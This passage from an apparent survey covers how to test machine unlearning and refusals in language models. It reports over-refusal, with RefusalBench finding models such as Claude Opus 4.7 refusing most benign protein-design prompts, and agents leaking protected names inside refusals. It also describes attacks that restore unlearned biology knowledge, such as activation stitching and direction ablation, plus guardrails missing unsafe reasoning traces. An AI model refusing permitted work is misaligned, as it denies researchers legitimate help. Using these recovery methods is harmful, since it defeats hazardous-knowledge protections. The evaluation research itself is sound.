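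Probes can also err in the other direction, because a flexible probe with enough training data may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a check for probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. The tester assigns every word in the vocabulary a random label, trains the same kind of probe on those labels and subtracts:

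$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The control task's labels are random, so the model cannot have encoded them, and any success on the task comes from the probe. In the experiments, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is a good reason to prefer linear ones.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that in this control a word like "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so the best strategy is pure memorisation, unlike in real language. Newer controls target the specific shortcut a tester suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes might have been detecting only how far along a chain of reasoning an activation came from. Shuffling the labels among activations from the same position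 accounted for this, and all 50 main probes still beat their controls. For an unlearned model, however, the most important control is a model that was never trained on the material, because shuffled labels cannot show what any network would have learned without it.

### Why zero is the wrong target

It is possible to push a linear probe's score all the way to zero. LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, makes the smallest linear change to the activations that hides a concept from every linear probe. It relies on the fact that a linear probe can beat a constant answer only if the two groups have different average activations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues derive a related bound for their own edit:

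$$R^2 \le \frac{t}{1+t},\qquad t=\pi\,\|\delta\|^2$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of inputs that belong to the forgotten group, and $\delta$ is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured relative to the spread of the data to be kept. Deleting the direction of $\delta$ makes both $t$ and the probe's score zero. When the team did this for the cats in CIFAR-10, $R^2$ on the training images fell from 0.814 to zero, apart from rounding error.

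The guarantee is narrow. Suppose one group's activations are all at 0 and the other's are half at $-a$ and half at $+a$. The averages are equal and $R^2$ is zero, yet a cut-off between 0 and $a$ sorts 75% of the cases correctly. Later layers can also make such a pattern readable to a linear probe again. In the network meant to forget the digit 3, the score was 0.014 at the edited layer and 0.46 one layer later.

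Zero would also be the wrong goal even if a method could reach it everywhere. The team trained five networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 without the cat images and compared them with networks that had unlearned cats. For the third column, they fitted a new read-out on images of all ten classes.

| Network | Cats recognised at the output | With a new read-out | $R^2$ of a cat probe |
|---|---|---|---|
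| Original | 83.8% | 85.1% | 0.675 |
| Retrained without cats | 0.0% | 65.8% | 0.394 |
| Fine-tuning | 7.2% | 83.3% | 0.607 |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 87.6% | 0.628 |
| One-layer edit | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.003 |

The features that a network learns from dogs, deer and the other classes are enough to pick out two thirds of the cats. If no read-out can pick out any cats from a network, someone has evidently removed them, since a read-out could find some even in a network that had never seen a cat. Similarly, an unlearned language model that never guesses right has probably learned to avoid the answer.

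The team therefore compares each layer with a band of retrained networks. If $\mathcal R_\ell(f)$ is the probe score of model $f$ at layer $\ell$, and $\bar{\mathcal R}_\ell$ is the average score of the retrained networks there, then

$$\text{ProbeGap}_\ell(f)=\left|\mathcal R_\ell(f)-\bar{\mathcal R}_\ell\right|$$

With a new read-out, the five retrained networks scored between 64.6% and 67.2%. SalUn scored about 22 points above their average, which suggests hidden knowledge. The one-layer edit scored about 66 points below it and has erased too much. The formula drops the sign of the difference, so a tester should report which side of the band a model falls on. With the digit 3, none of the approximate methods landed inside the band on every probe. An edit based on LEACE also missed the band, falling below it.

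A result inside the band is weaker evidence than one outside it, since it covers only the probes that the tester chose. Yong and colleagues apply the same rule to their band of ten retrained networks: falling inside it doesn't prove that a model forgot, although falling outside it shows a detectable difference from retraining. They compare the overall geometry of the activations, using a similarity score that is 1 for a perfect match. On forgotten pictures, a network retrained in the same way scored 0.800 against the band, and the original network scored 0.580. SCRUB, an unlearning method that reached 0% accuracy on the forgotten class, scored 0.517, so unlearning had moved the network further from the retrained ones. A low score may also come from general damage to the network, as with one method that scored 0.017 after its accuracy on the remaining classes had fallen to 28%.

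Retraining ResNet-18 takes about three minutes, so it is easy to get a band from five or ten runs. Large language models usually take too much compute to retrain that many times, so researchers who work on them have had to find other comparisons.

### Transplanting activations between language models

One of these is activation stitching, which Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, applied to three unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B. They gave the same WMDP biology question to the original model (the donor) and an unlearned model (the receiver). At one layer, they replaced the receiver's activations for every token with the donor's, then ran the receiver's remaining layers. This is equivalent to running the donor's first layers followed by the receiver's later ones.

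Of the three methods, RMU changes only layers 6 to 8 in the team's numbering. ELM changes layers 5 to 8. According to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), ELM trains a model to suppress the words it associates with expertise in the subject. SimNPO changes the whole model. The original model's accuracy was 65.0%.

| Unlearning method | Unlearned accuracy | Stitched after layer | Stitched accuracy |
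|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 30.6% | 6 | 63.2% |
| ELM | 24.3% | 7 | 62.5% |
| SimNPO | 46.0% | 14 | 65.4% |

For RMU this recovers about 95% of the gap, even though two of its three altered layers still run after the transplant. But Sharma and Trivedi warn that the donor may have supplied the knowledge. To check, they gave the donor the same question with the answer options in a different order. The stitched RMU model chose the letter that was correct in the donor's version 60.6% of the time and the one that was correct in its own version 12.6% of the time. They conclude that the donor's activations carry the answer into the stitched model.

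That conclusion is slightly too strong. After a full transplant, the receiver's later layers get only the donor's version of the question, so the stitched model would output the donor's letter even if all the biology knowledge were in those layers. The check shows that the stitched model answers the donor's question, but not which half contains the knowledge needed to answer it.

The team restored one original layer of the RMU model at a time, leaving the other two altered layers in place. Accuracy rose to 63% with layer 6 restored and 62% with layer 7. Since restoring either layer alone was enough, the missing knowledge cannot have been in just one of them, and most of it was probably in the many layers that RMU never changed.

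They also tested for the knowledge without a donor. Linear probes on the unlearned models' activations picked the right letter 33% of the time for RMU, 32% for ELM and 53% for SimNPO, compared with 67% for the original model. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 23% to 28%. When the probes instead judged each option separately as correct or not, they scored 48%, 51% and 59%, compared with 63% for the original. RMU and ELM therefore retained almost none of the knowledge as measured by the first probe design, but a good deal of it as measured by the second.

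The best evidence of retention came from a direction computed using only the unlearned model. The team took the model's average activations on WMDP biology questions, subtracted its average on general exam questions, and deleted the resulting direction at one layer. On 891 held-out questions, accuracy rose from 31.0% to 48.9% for RMU and from 24.1% to 39.4% for ELM, recovering roughly half of the gap for RMU and somewhat over a third for ELM. Scores on the general exam did not fall, and random vectors of the same size did not help. Anyone who has downloaded one of these models could do the same with two public sets of questions.

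## Models never trained on the protected material

Removing a direction or fitting a new read-out cannot bring back knowledge that a model never had. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text filtered to exclude material about biological threats, then tried to teach them the missing material. These models serve as the retrained reference.

### Filtering the training text

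The team had a language model list key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. A program then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents passed without further review. The stricter of two filters discarded the rest. The looser one did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it sent flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

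Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. On WMDP biology questions without lettered options, the filtered models scored at the level of guessing. The team found no loss of ability outside biology.

They then fine-tuned the models on the forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the best existing safeguards. They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, much like RMU. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' WMDP scores unchanged. This is the clearest contrast with the models that regained their biology knowledge after training on school arithmetic, because unrelated training can only uncover knowledge that a model already has.

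In one apparent exception, the filtered models' multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far when the team altered the models' activations directly. Scores on the version without options did not, so the team suspects that the attack taught the models tricks for multiple-choice tests.

### What the answers look like

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content from training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual tokens because filtering whole documents leaves occasional medical sentences in articles about other subjects. A classifier marked the medical tokens, which were replaced with a placeholder that the model did not learn to predict. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With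 document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not in other subjects.

The filtered models often wrote fluent nonsense when asked about health. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then repeated the word "bacteria" over and over. Another was coherent and gave dry lips as a possible symptom of heart disease. Gibberish can therefore come from real ignorance as well as from a method like RMU, and a surface test would not distinguish the two causes.

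These models could still learn to refuse. After the same refusal training, the model trained without medical tokens declined about twice as many unseen health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that it only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If so, developers can train a model to decline questions about dangerous facts without teaching it those facts.

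### How much retraining ignorance withstands

In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* are therefore not a general measure of how much training a filtered model needs to learn what was filtered out.

Much of the difference probably comes from the tests, so a retraining budget means little without the test used to decide that the knowledge is back. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted text, which can improve as the model picks up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, before it can answer many questions. Their filter worked on whole documents, so the model had probably already learned some medicine. They also gave the attacker the learning rate that worked fastest, whereas O'Brien and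 colleagues fixed theirs in advance.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that even 300 million tokens is not very much. Somebody who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually run many thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get, and note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

### What filtering cannot prevent

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if given it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. Adding circuit breaking made them fail it, because the scrambling also interferes with reading about the subject. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. A filtered model connected to a search engine may therefore fail to protect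 any information the search engine can find.

Filtering also seems to do little to reduce toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests. The team tentatively suggests that this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency to be rude does not depend on particular facts.

The main practical limit is that filtering has to happen before training. It cannot help with a model that already exists or a danger nobody thought of in time, and correcting a mistake in the filter requires training again.

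### Planning for removal during training

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, deal with imperfect filters by collecting the unwanted knowledge in a small reserved part of the network. Text labelled as biology changes only the reserved parameters, and the model trains on some of the other text with those parameters switched off. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

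Unlabelled biology text mostly ends up there too, since the reserved part already handles the subject and so receives the stronger updates. The team measured this effect with a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. When they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, the model's remaining Spanish was only as good as 965,000 tokens would have taught an ordinary model, or

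$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.7\%$$

A 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia with this method needed 350 fine-tuning steps to match an unfiltered model on biology. Models needed 50 steps after RMU, and 325 or 350 after filtering, depending on how strict the filter was. The method slowed general learning by about 6%. The models are tiny by current standards, and the team expects them to have the same open-book weakness as filtered ones.

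Glarou and Jaggi go further than removing medical documents from the training data. Every 50 steps of ordinary training, they insert one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. In a billion-parameter model, this raised the retraining needed from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million, about 20 times as much. Adding RMU to the filtered model after training raised it only to 0.15 million. But 2.09 million tokens is just 0.01% of what the model had trained on, and with longer fine-tuning, the added steps' advantage over token filtering on medical questions disappeared.

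### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Most developers already have a trained model and would like it to behave as if they had filtered the data. Distillation offers one way. It trains a student model to copy the next-token probabilities of a teacher, by lowering

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)=\sum_v p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to token $v$. The sum is zero only if the two agree on every token.

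*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) trained two students to match the outputs of a teacher that had learned English but never Korean. One student had already learned both languages, and the other started from random parameters. Both matched the teacher almost perfectly. The team then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual student learned it much faster than the teacher, while the student that started from random parameters learned it about as slowly as the teacher. The bilingual student had learned to keep Korean out of its answers, so the proof that outputs cannot establish removal describes something that happens in ordinary training.

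In practice, no available teacher model completely lacks the protected knowledge, so the team used an unlearned model. The student trains only on the teacher's outputs, so it can't copy what no longer appears in them. These students resisted retraining much better than their teachers, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data. The developer has to label less than 0.01% of the training data. However, a badly unlearned teacher produces a worse student. In arithmetic, where the team tried to remove multiplication and division, RMU had damaged addition and subtraction and left some of the unwanted skill, and its student did worse than the others.

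Training a fresh student is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$ stands for the unlearned model's parameters, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ scales the noise, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to give up. A larger $\alpha$ costs more computing and gives more resistance. At its strongest, UNDO matched the filtered model's resistance for 60–80% of the computing. The hardest test was again 500 steps, with the learning rate that worked best for the attacker.

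The results on WMDP are weaker. The team applied a mild version of UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and tested the result against seven kinds of retraining attack. UNDO slowed relearning, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The repair had used only 0.015% as much text as the original training, which the team thinks was too little.

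Siddiqui et al. found that unlearned image classifiers often regained accuracy on unusual forgotten images even when fine-tuned on the retain set alone. The classifiers that best resisted this were those whose parameters had moved furthest from the original model's, and methods designed to increase this distance worked even better. This link between distance and resistance may explain why training from scratch helps.

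### Changing the directions that retraining leaves alone

Xiao and colleagues keep the trained model but try to choose better which parts of its activations to change. They sort the directions in the activations by how much the forget-set text varies along them. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes these, and retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change. Under a simplified model of training, the share that retraining reverses along direction $k$ is

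$$\text{share reversed}_k\approx 1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variation along that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variation.

Xiao and colleagues' method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the forget loss. They combined it with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values, and with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the parameter updates. They then used Deeb and Roger's test, retraining on 80% of the forget set and measuring accuracy on the rest. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP biology. The original model scored 64.0%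 on WMDP biology and 65.1% on MMLU.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | Gap recovered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% | 45.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 85% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% | 81% | 60.3% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 18% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 9% | 64.5% |

The last row is a very good result, with accuracy after retraining close to guessing and almost no general damage. Most of the improvement came from CIR, since MCU alone hardly helped. With both techniques, retraining recovered 18% of the gap in cybersecurity and 12% for the dates of historical events. The team left tests of quantization and jailbreak prompts to future work. Quantization should be tested first, since it has undone other unlearning without any retraining.

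### Deletion that is exact

For some simple models, nobody has to test whether deletion worked. Suppose a club publishes the average age of its ten members, which is 40, and keeps the total, 400. When a 49-year-old member leaves, the club subtracts 49 and divides 351 by nine. The new average, 39, is exactly what the club would have got by averaging the other nine ages from scratch.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built image classifiers that work in the same way. Filters that people designed in advance turn each picture into a list of numbers, $\phi$. A formula then gives the read-out weights $W$:

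$$G=\sum\phi\phi^{\top},\qquad B=\sum\phi y^{\top},\qquad W=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}B$$

Here $y$ marks the picture's correct class, $\lambda$ is a setting that keeps the weights small, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The pictures affect the weights only through the two sums, so a developer can delete a picture by subtracting its share from each sum and solving for the weights again.

The choices the classifier makes during training are harder to handle. It picks $\lambda$ from a list by testing each value, and it labels extra pictures and then learns from those labels. Deleting a picture can change these choices. The team's method calculates how far the weights moved, which limits how much any score can have changed. It then rechecks only the choices where a change of that size could overturn the winner's lead. In 2,400 deletion requests on three picture collections, the result matched full retraining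 every time, apart from rounding error.

The guarantee greatly reduces accuracy. The classifier labeled only 49% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly with the hand-designed filters. With features from a large pretrained network it reached 98%, but the guarantee then did not cover the pictures used to train that network.

### Comparing the model before and after

Exact deletion doesn't hide what somebody deleted. Anyone who saw the club's average before and after the change, and knows that one of ten members left, can calculate that the member was 49. The classifier has the same problem, because the difference between its old and new weights depends directly on the deleted pictures.

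To measure the leak, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave an attacker a set of candidate pictures and asked it to identify the ones the developer had deleted. They scored the attack by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it ranks a random deleted picture above a random one that was not deleted. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. An attacker with only the new model did no better than guessing. An attacker with both the old and new models scored between 0.89 and 0.98 for batches of 250 deletions, depending on the pictures and features, and 0.9998 in a test with a single deletion. The team deliberately used classifiers that fitted their training pictures too closely, so a well-tuned model might leak less.

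With language models, an attacker can recover deleted text as well as recognise it. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned two models on a set of documents, then started again from the same pretrained models without a tenth of the documents. Their attacker knows the first half of each deleted passage and has both the old model's next-token probabilities, $p_{\text{old}}$, and the new one's, $p_{\text{new}}$. The attack exaggerates the difference between them:

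$$\log q=\log p_{\text{new}}+w\,(\log p_{\text{old}}-\log p_{\text{new}})$$

The attack picks the token with the highest $q$ at each step, excluding tokens that had extremely low probability under the old model. With $w=2$, $q$ is proportional to $p_{\text{old}}^2/p_{\text{new}}$. Suppose the old model gave the true next word a probability of 40% and a common word 50%, while the new model gives them 10% and 50%. The old model alone would produce the common word. The attack picks the true word, which scores 1.6 against 0.5 for the common word, because only the true word became less likely after the deletion.

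The table shows how many of the deleted passages each approach completed word for word.

| Documents and model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE, Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP, Llama-2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

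Much of this danger comes from the old model, which an attacker could have exploited even if nothing had been deleted. The rest exists only because the developer released a second model without the passages. A company can switch off its old model, but it cannot take back copies people have downloaded or probabilities an attacker has saved. Wu and colleagues also tried the attack on simulated medical records, where an attacker might know a patient's name and date of birth and want the diagnosis. Having both models again revealed more than having the old one alone.

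## Refusals that give away what they decline to give

A model can refuse to disclose protected information and still include that information in the refusal. Testers often count these refusals as successes because the model declined the request. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, came across such refusals while studying AI agents that handle trade documents.

The documents were certificates of origin, which state which country goods come from. The data-sharing agreement required the names of the exporter, the producer and the consignee (the company receiving the goods) to stay anonymous. In one of Lee and Lee's experiments, every model had the protected names in its context, and only the wording of its instructions was meant to prevent it from disclosing them. They then gave each model adversarial tasks.

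In 52 of 895 trials, or 5.8%, the final answer contained a protected value. In 27 of those 52, the model quoted the value while declining the request, as in the invented reply "I can't disclose that the consignee is Harbour Foods". A program that looks for phrases such as "I can't" would mark this reply as safe. A tester who treated every refusal as safe would have reported 25 leaks, fewer than half the real number.

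These figures are weak evidence of how often an ordinary chatbot would do this. The experiment showed the model the value every time, so the refusals repeated something the model had just read, whereas an unlearned model would have to produce it from its parameters. The leaks also clustered in a few of the nine configurations (each a model paired with the software that ran it), and three configurations never leaked. Each configuration repeated the same 20 tasks five times, so the 27 refusals may come from only a few situations.

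A separate test on the same nine configurations points to a remedy. With instructions alone, the models leaked in 56 of 219 adversarial trials, 47 of them involving one small open model, Qwen3-8B. When software masked the names before the certificate reached the model, there were no leaks in 219 trials, and the models completed ordinary tasks as often as before. However, the software masked only the fields designated as containing names. In seven further documents, the protected value was somewhere else, such as in a free-text remark, and the software failed to mask it in all seven.

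### Reasoning traces that precede a refusal

Reasoning models write a reasoning trace before their final answer, and the trace can contain what the answer withholds. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get a banned spray past airport security. In its trace, the model describes ways to hide the spray, then declines to help in its final answer.

The TRACE benchmark tests guardrail models, which flag unsafe text so that a service can block it. To build it, 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57% of them unsafe, were run through four small open models, and 5,000 combinations of prompt, trace and answer were kept. Three larger models voted on whether each part was unsafe and quoted the passage that justified their vote. Human annotators reviewed the cases where none of the quotations matched the text.

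Overall, 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers were unsafe. These are separate totals, so they don't show how often an unsafe trace came before a safe answer. That share could be anywhere from about 1%, if nearly every unsafe trace led to an unsafe answer, to 46%, if none did. The totals also aren't rates for unmodified models, because two of the four models were copies with their refusals suppressed by the same kind of edit that failed to bring back the biology in ILU-RMU. The team included these copies to get a wider range of behaviour.

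The team scored 18 guardrail models by F1, which combines the share of unsafe texts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The average was 75.8% for prompts, 70.5% for answers and 66.3% for traces. Even the best model on traces, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 13.7% of unsafe traces and flagged 15.8% of safe ones.

Guardrails were also poor at identifying the unsafe passage. When they explained a verdict on a trace, the wording of the explanation scored at most 14.9% for overlap with the marked passage. The scores may be low partly because the measure penalises explanations that describe the right passage in different words.

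Li, Wang and colleagues had found the same weakness a year earlier in *Reasoning Shield* (2025). The guardrail LlamaGuard-4 had an F1 of 44.7% on Grok-3's answers and 29.3% on its reasoning traces. Traces are long and often contradict themselves, and the team found that a safe conclusion could mislead guardrails into overlooking a harmful step in the middle. They also point out that developers reward reasoning models mostly for the final answer, so training does little to keep harmful content out of the earlier steps.

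Their own labels classify each trace as safe, as giving partial or conceptual information about a harmful method, or as giving enough detail to act on. This three-level scale is closer to a semantic test than a choice between safe and unsafe, because the annotator has to consider what a reader could do with the text.

Whether a harmful trace matters depends on who can read it. According to *Reasoning Shield*, almost all providers of reasoning models in 2025 showed users the traces, including the providers of commercial models such as Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7. A company can hide traces in its own interface, but anyone who runs a downloaded model can read everything it writes, so a refusal at the end of a harmful trace doesn't keep the information from them.

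### Models that hedge and then help

A refusal rate is a surface test applied to many answers, and it can mislead in both directions. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts come in 47 groups of three, and within each group the task stays the same while the target becomes riskier. The benign version involves a human protein with no biosecurity flag. The borderline version involves a pathogen that requires a high-security laboratory or is on the World Health Organization's priority list. The dual-use version involves a toxin or one of the most tightly controlled pathogens, where the same work could serve medicine or a weapon.

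Each model answered every prompt five times, and in most cases a panel of three other models classified the answers as compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal or non-responsive. The combined rate of direct and indirect refusals across all prompts ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The table also shows some of the models in between. Its last three columns cover only dual-use prompts and exclude the few non-responsive answers.

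| Model | Benign, refused | Dual-use, refused | Dual-use, partly answered | Dual-use, fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 2.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 21.3% | 32.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 64.3% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 36.2% | 59.1% |
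| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 11.5% | 87.2% |

Nine of the 18 frontier models (the team counted Llama separately) refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly answered at least 10% of them. The team calls this pattern "hedge-but-help". A refusal rate can't show this pattern because it counts an answer that withholds the important steps the same way as a full answer.

The nine models have less in common than the label suggests. Seven of them fully answered more than half of the dual-use prompts. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, mostly answers, and hedging is a minor part of its behavior. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fits the label much better. Only 32.4% of the group's 540 partial answers gave a safety-related reason. In many of the others, the model may have hedged because it lacked information or was unsure of its ability.

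Weidener and colleagues did not grade how useful the partial answers were, leaving that to a later version. They say the answers could range from a full protocol with a disclaimer to a pointer towards related but harmless material. RefusalBench therefore shows a gap in what refusal rates capture, but it does not measure whether the partial answers gave away protected information.

The paper is mainly about refusals of legitimate research. On average, the models refused 20% of the benign prompts, which are ordinary drug-design tasks. Researchers increasingly use language models to run chains of design software, and a refusal at any step stops the whole chain. Across the three Claude Opus versions tested, the refusal rate for benign prompts rose from 32.9% in version 4.5 to 76.6% in version 4.7. The rate for dual-use prompts was 100% in all three, so the extra refusals added no caution where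 it mattered. Nearly all the Claude refusals had the same recorded reason, so a filter around the model may have produced many of them.

To separate caution from blanket refusal, the team subtracts one rate from the other:

$$J = \text{refusal rate on dual-use prompts} - \text{refusal rate on benign prompts}$$

Grok 4.20 scores best, at 0.787, although it ranks seventh by overall refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 refuses most often but scores 0.038 because it refuses almost everything.

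This is a better measure than the refusal rate, but it assumes that a model should refuse the dual-use prompts, which also have a legitimate research purpose. One is a request for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which someone developing a treatment might also want. The team also wrote 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. If these replace the dual-use prompts in the formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score rises from 0.132 to 0.922. The model recognised openly harmful requests and was willing to help with the ambiguous ones, which some developers would consider the right behaviour.

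### Labels that disagree about the same answer

Two benchmarks can label the same answer differently. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early and widely tested classifier for refusals. Under its instructions to human annotators, a response that does some of the requested tasks and declines others is a "selective refusal", which counts as a refusal. A response that first declines or gives a warning and then answers counts as compliance.

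In one of their worked examples, a user asks about the science and history of explosive devices, and the model explains the science but declines to discuss the history. Annotators were to mark this as a refusal, even though the user got half of what they wanted. RefusalBench counts an answer that addresses the task but omits substantial parts as partial compliance and excludes it from the refusal rate. A model that often answers this way would look strict under the first scheme but permissive under RefusalBench.

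WildGuard's annotators judge whether a response is harmful separately from whether it is a refusal, so a refusal is not assumed to be safe. To show why both labels are necessary, the paper gives the example of a user asking how to kill a Python process (a running program). A model that explains how and a model that refuses to discuss violence both give harmless responses, but only the explanation is useful.

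The harm label should cover a refusal that quotes a protected value, because the instructions list disclosing non-public personal or organisational information as a harm. But the annotator would have to know that the value was protected. "I can't disclose that the consignee is Harbour Foods" looks harmless to an annotator who hasn't seen the agreement behind the certificate.

People also find harm harder to judge than refusal. In WildGuard, three annotators labeled each item. They agreed fairly well on whether a response was a refusal, with a kappa of 0.72 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but less on whether it was harmful, with a kappa of 0.50. This may partly explain why refusal rates are so popular.

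Even recognising a refusal can be difficult. On a test set built from tricky but mostly harmless questions, a detector that searched for stock phrases had an F1 of 71.0%, compared with 92.8% for WildGuard and 98.1% for GPT-4. Its phrases included "I'm sorry, but" and "it is not safe", which can also open or accompany a full answer.

### Judging the content of the answer

In August 2025, OpenAI described a training method that no longer treats refusal as the goal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that refusal training teaches a model to judge the user's intent, refusing if it looks bad and otherwise answering in full. This works for openly malicious requests but does badly in fields such as biology, where a general answer is harmless but a detailed one may not be. The model can give or withhold the same information depending on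 how innocent the question sounds.

Under the new method, the model learns to choose between three kinds of response. It can answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a short reason and suggest alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response by

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $s$ is a safety score from 0 to 1 and $h$ is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. A serious violation of the policy sets $s$ to 0 and wipes out the reward, however helpful the response. A response can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked or by offering something useful in its place.

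In an invented example, a fully detailed answer to a risky question gets $h=1$ and $s=0.1$, a bare "I can't help with that" gets $h=0.1$ and $s=1$, and a general explanation gets $h=0.6$ and $s=1$. The first two earn 0.1 and the third earns 0.6, whereas refusal training would have rewarded the bare refusal.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to match, replacing a test of whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing with a test of whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The new test depends on what a would-be wrongdoer could learn from the response. A user who openly states a harmful intention still gets a refusal, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

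The team compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. The first pair differed only in safety training. The safe-completion model was safer than the refusal-trained one on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the others. It was also more helpful, especially on malicious prompts, where its safe answers scored more than a point higher on a four-point scale. It gave somewhat more unsafe answers in one category, malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, but the team thinks the additional failures were probably mild.

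The second pair was o3, trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, trained with safe completions. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, a grading model rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These two models differ in many other ways, so the safety training does not explain the whole gap. In the matched pair, both models were equally safe on the biology prompts, and the one trained with safe completions was about half a point more helpful.

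People who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the automatic grades. In the matched pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained answers. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%.

This approach has two gaps. The reward depends only on the prompt and the final response, so it doesn't penalise a trace that works out harmful details the response then omits. A refusal with reasons and alternatives also has more opportunities to leak information than a bare "I can't help with that", because an explanation of what the model is withholding, and why, could easily quote a company's name. Whether a grader catches that depends, as with WildGuard's annotators, on whether it knows what is protected.

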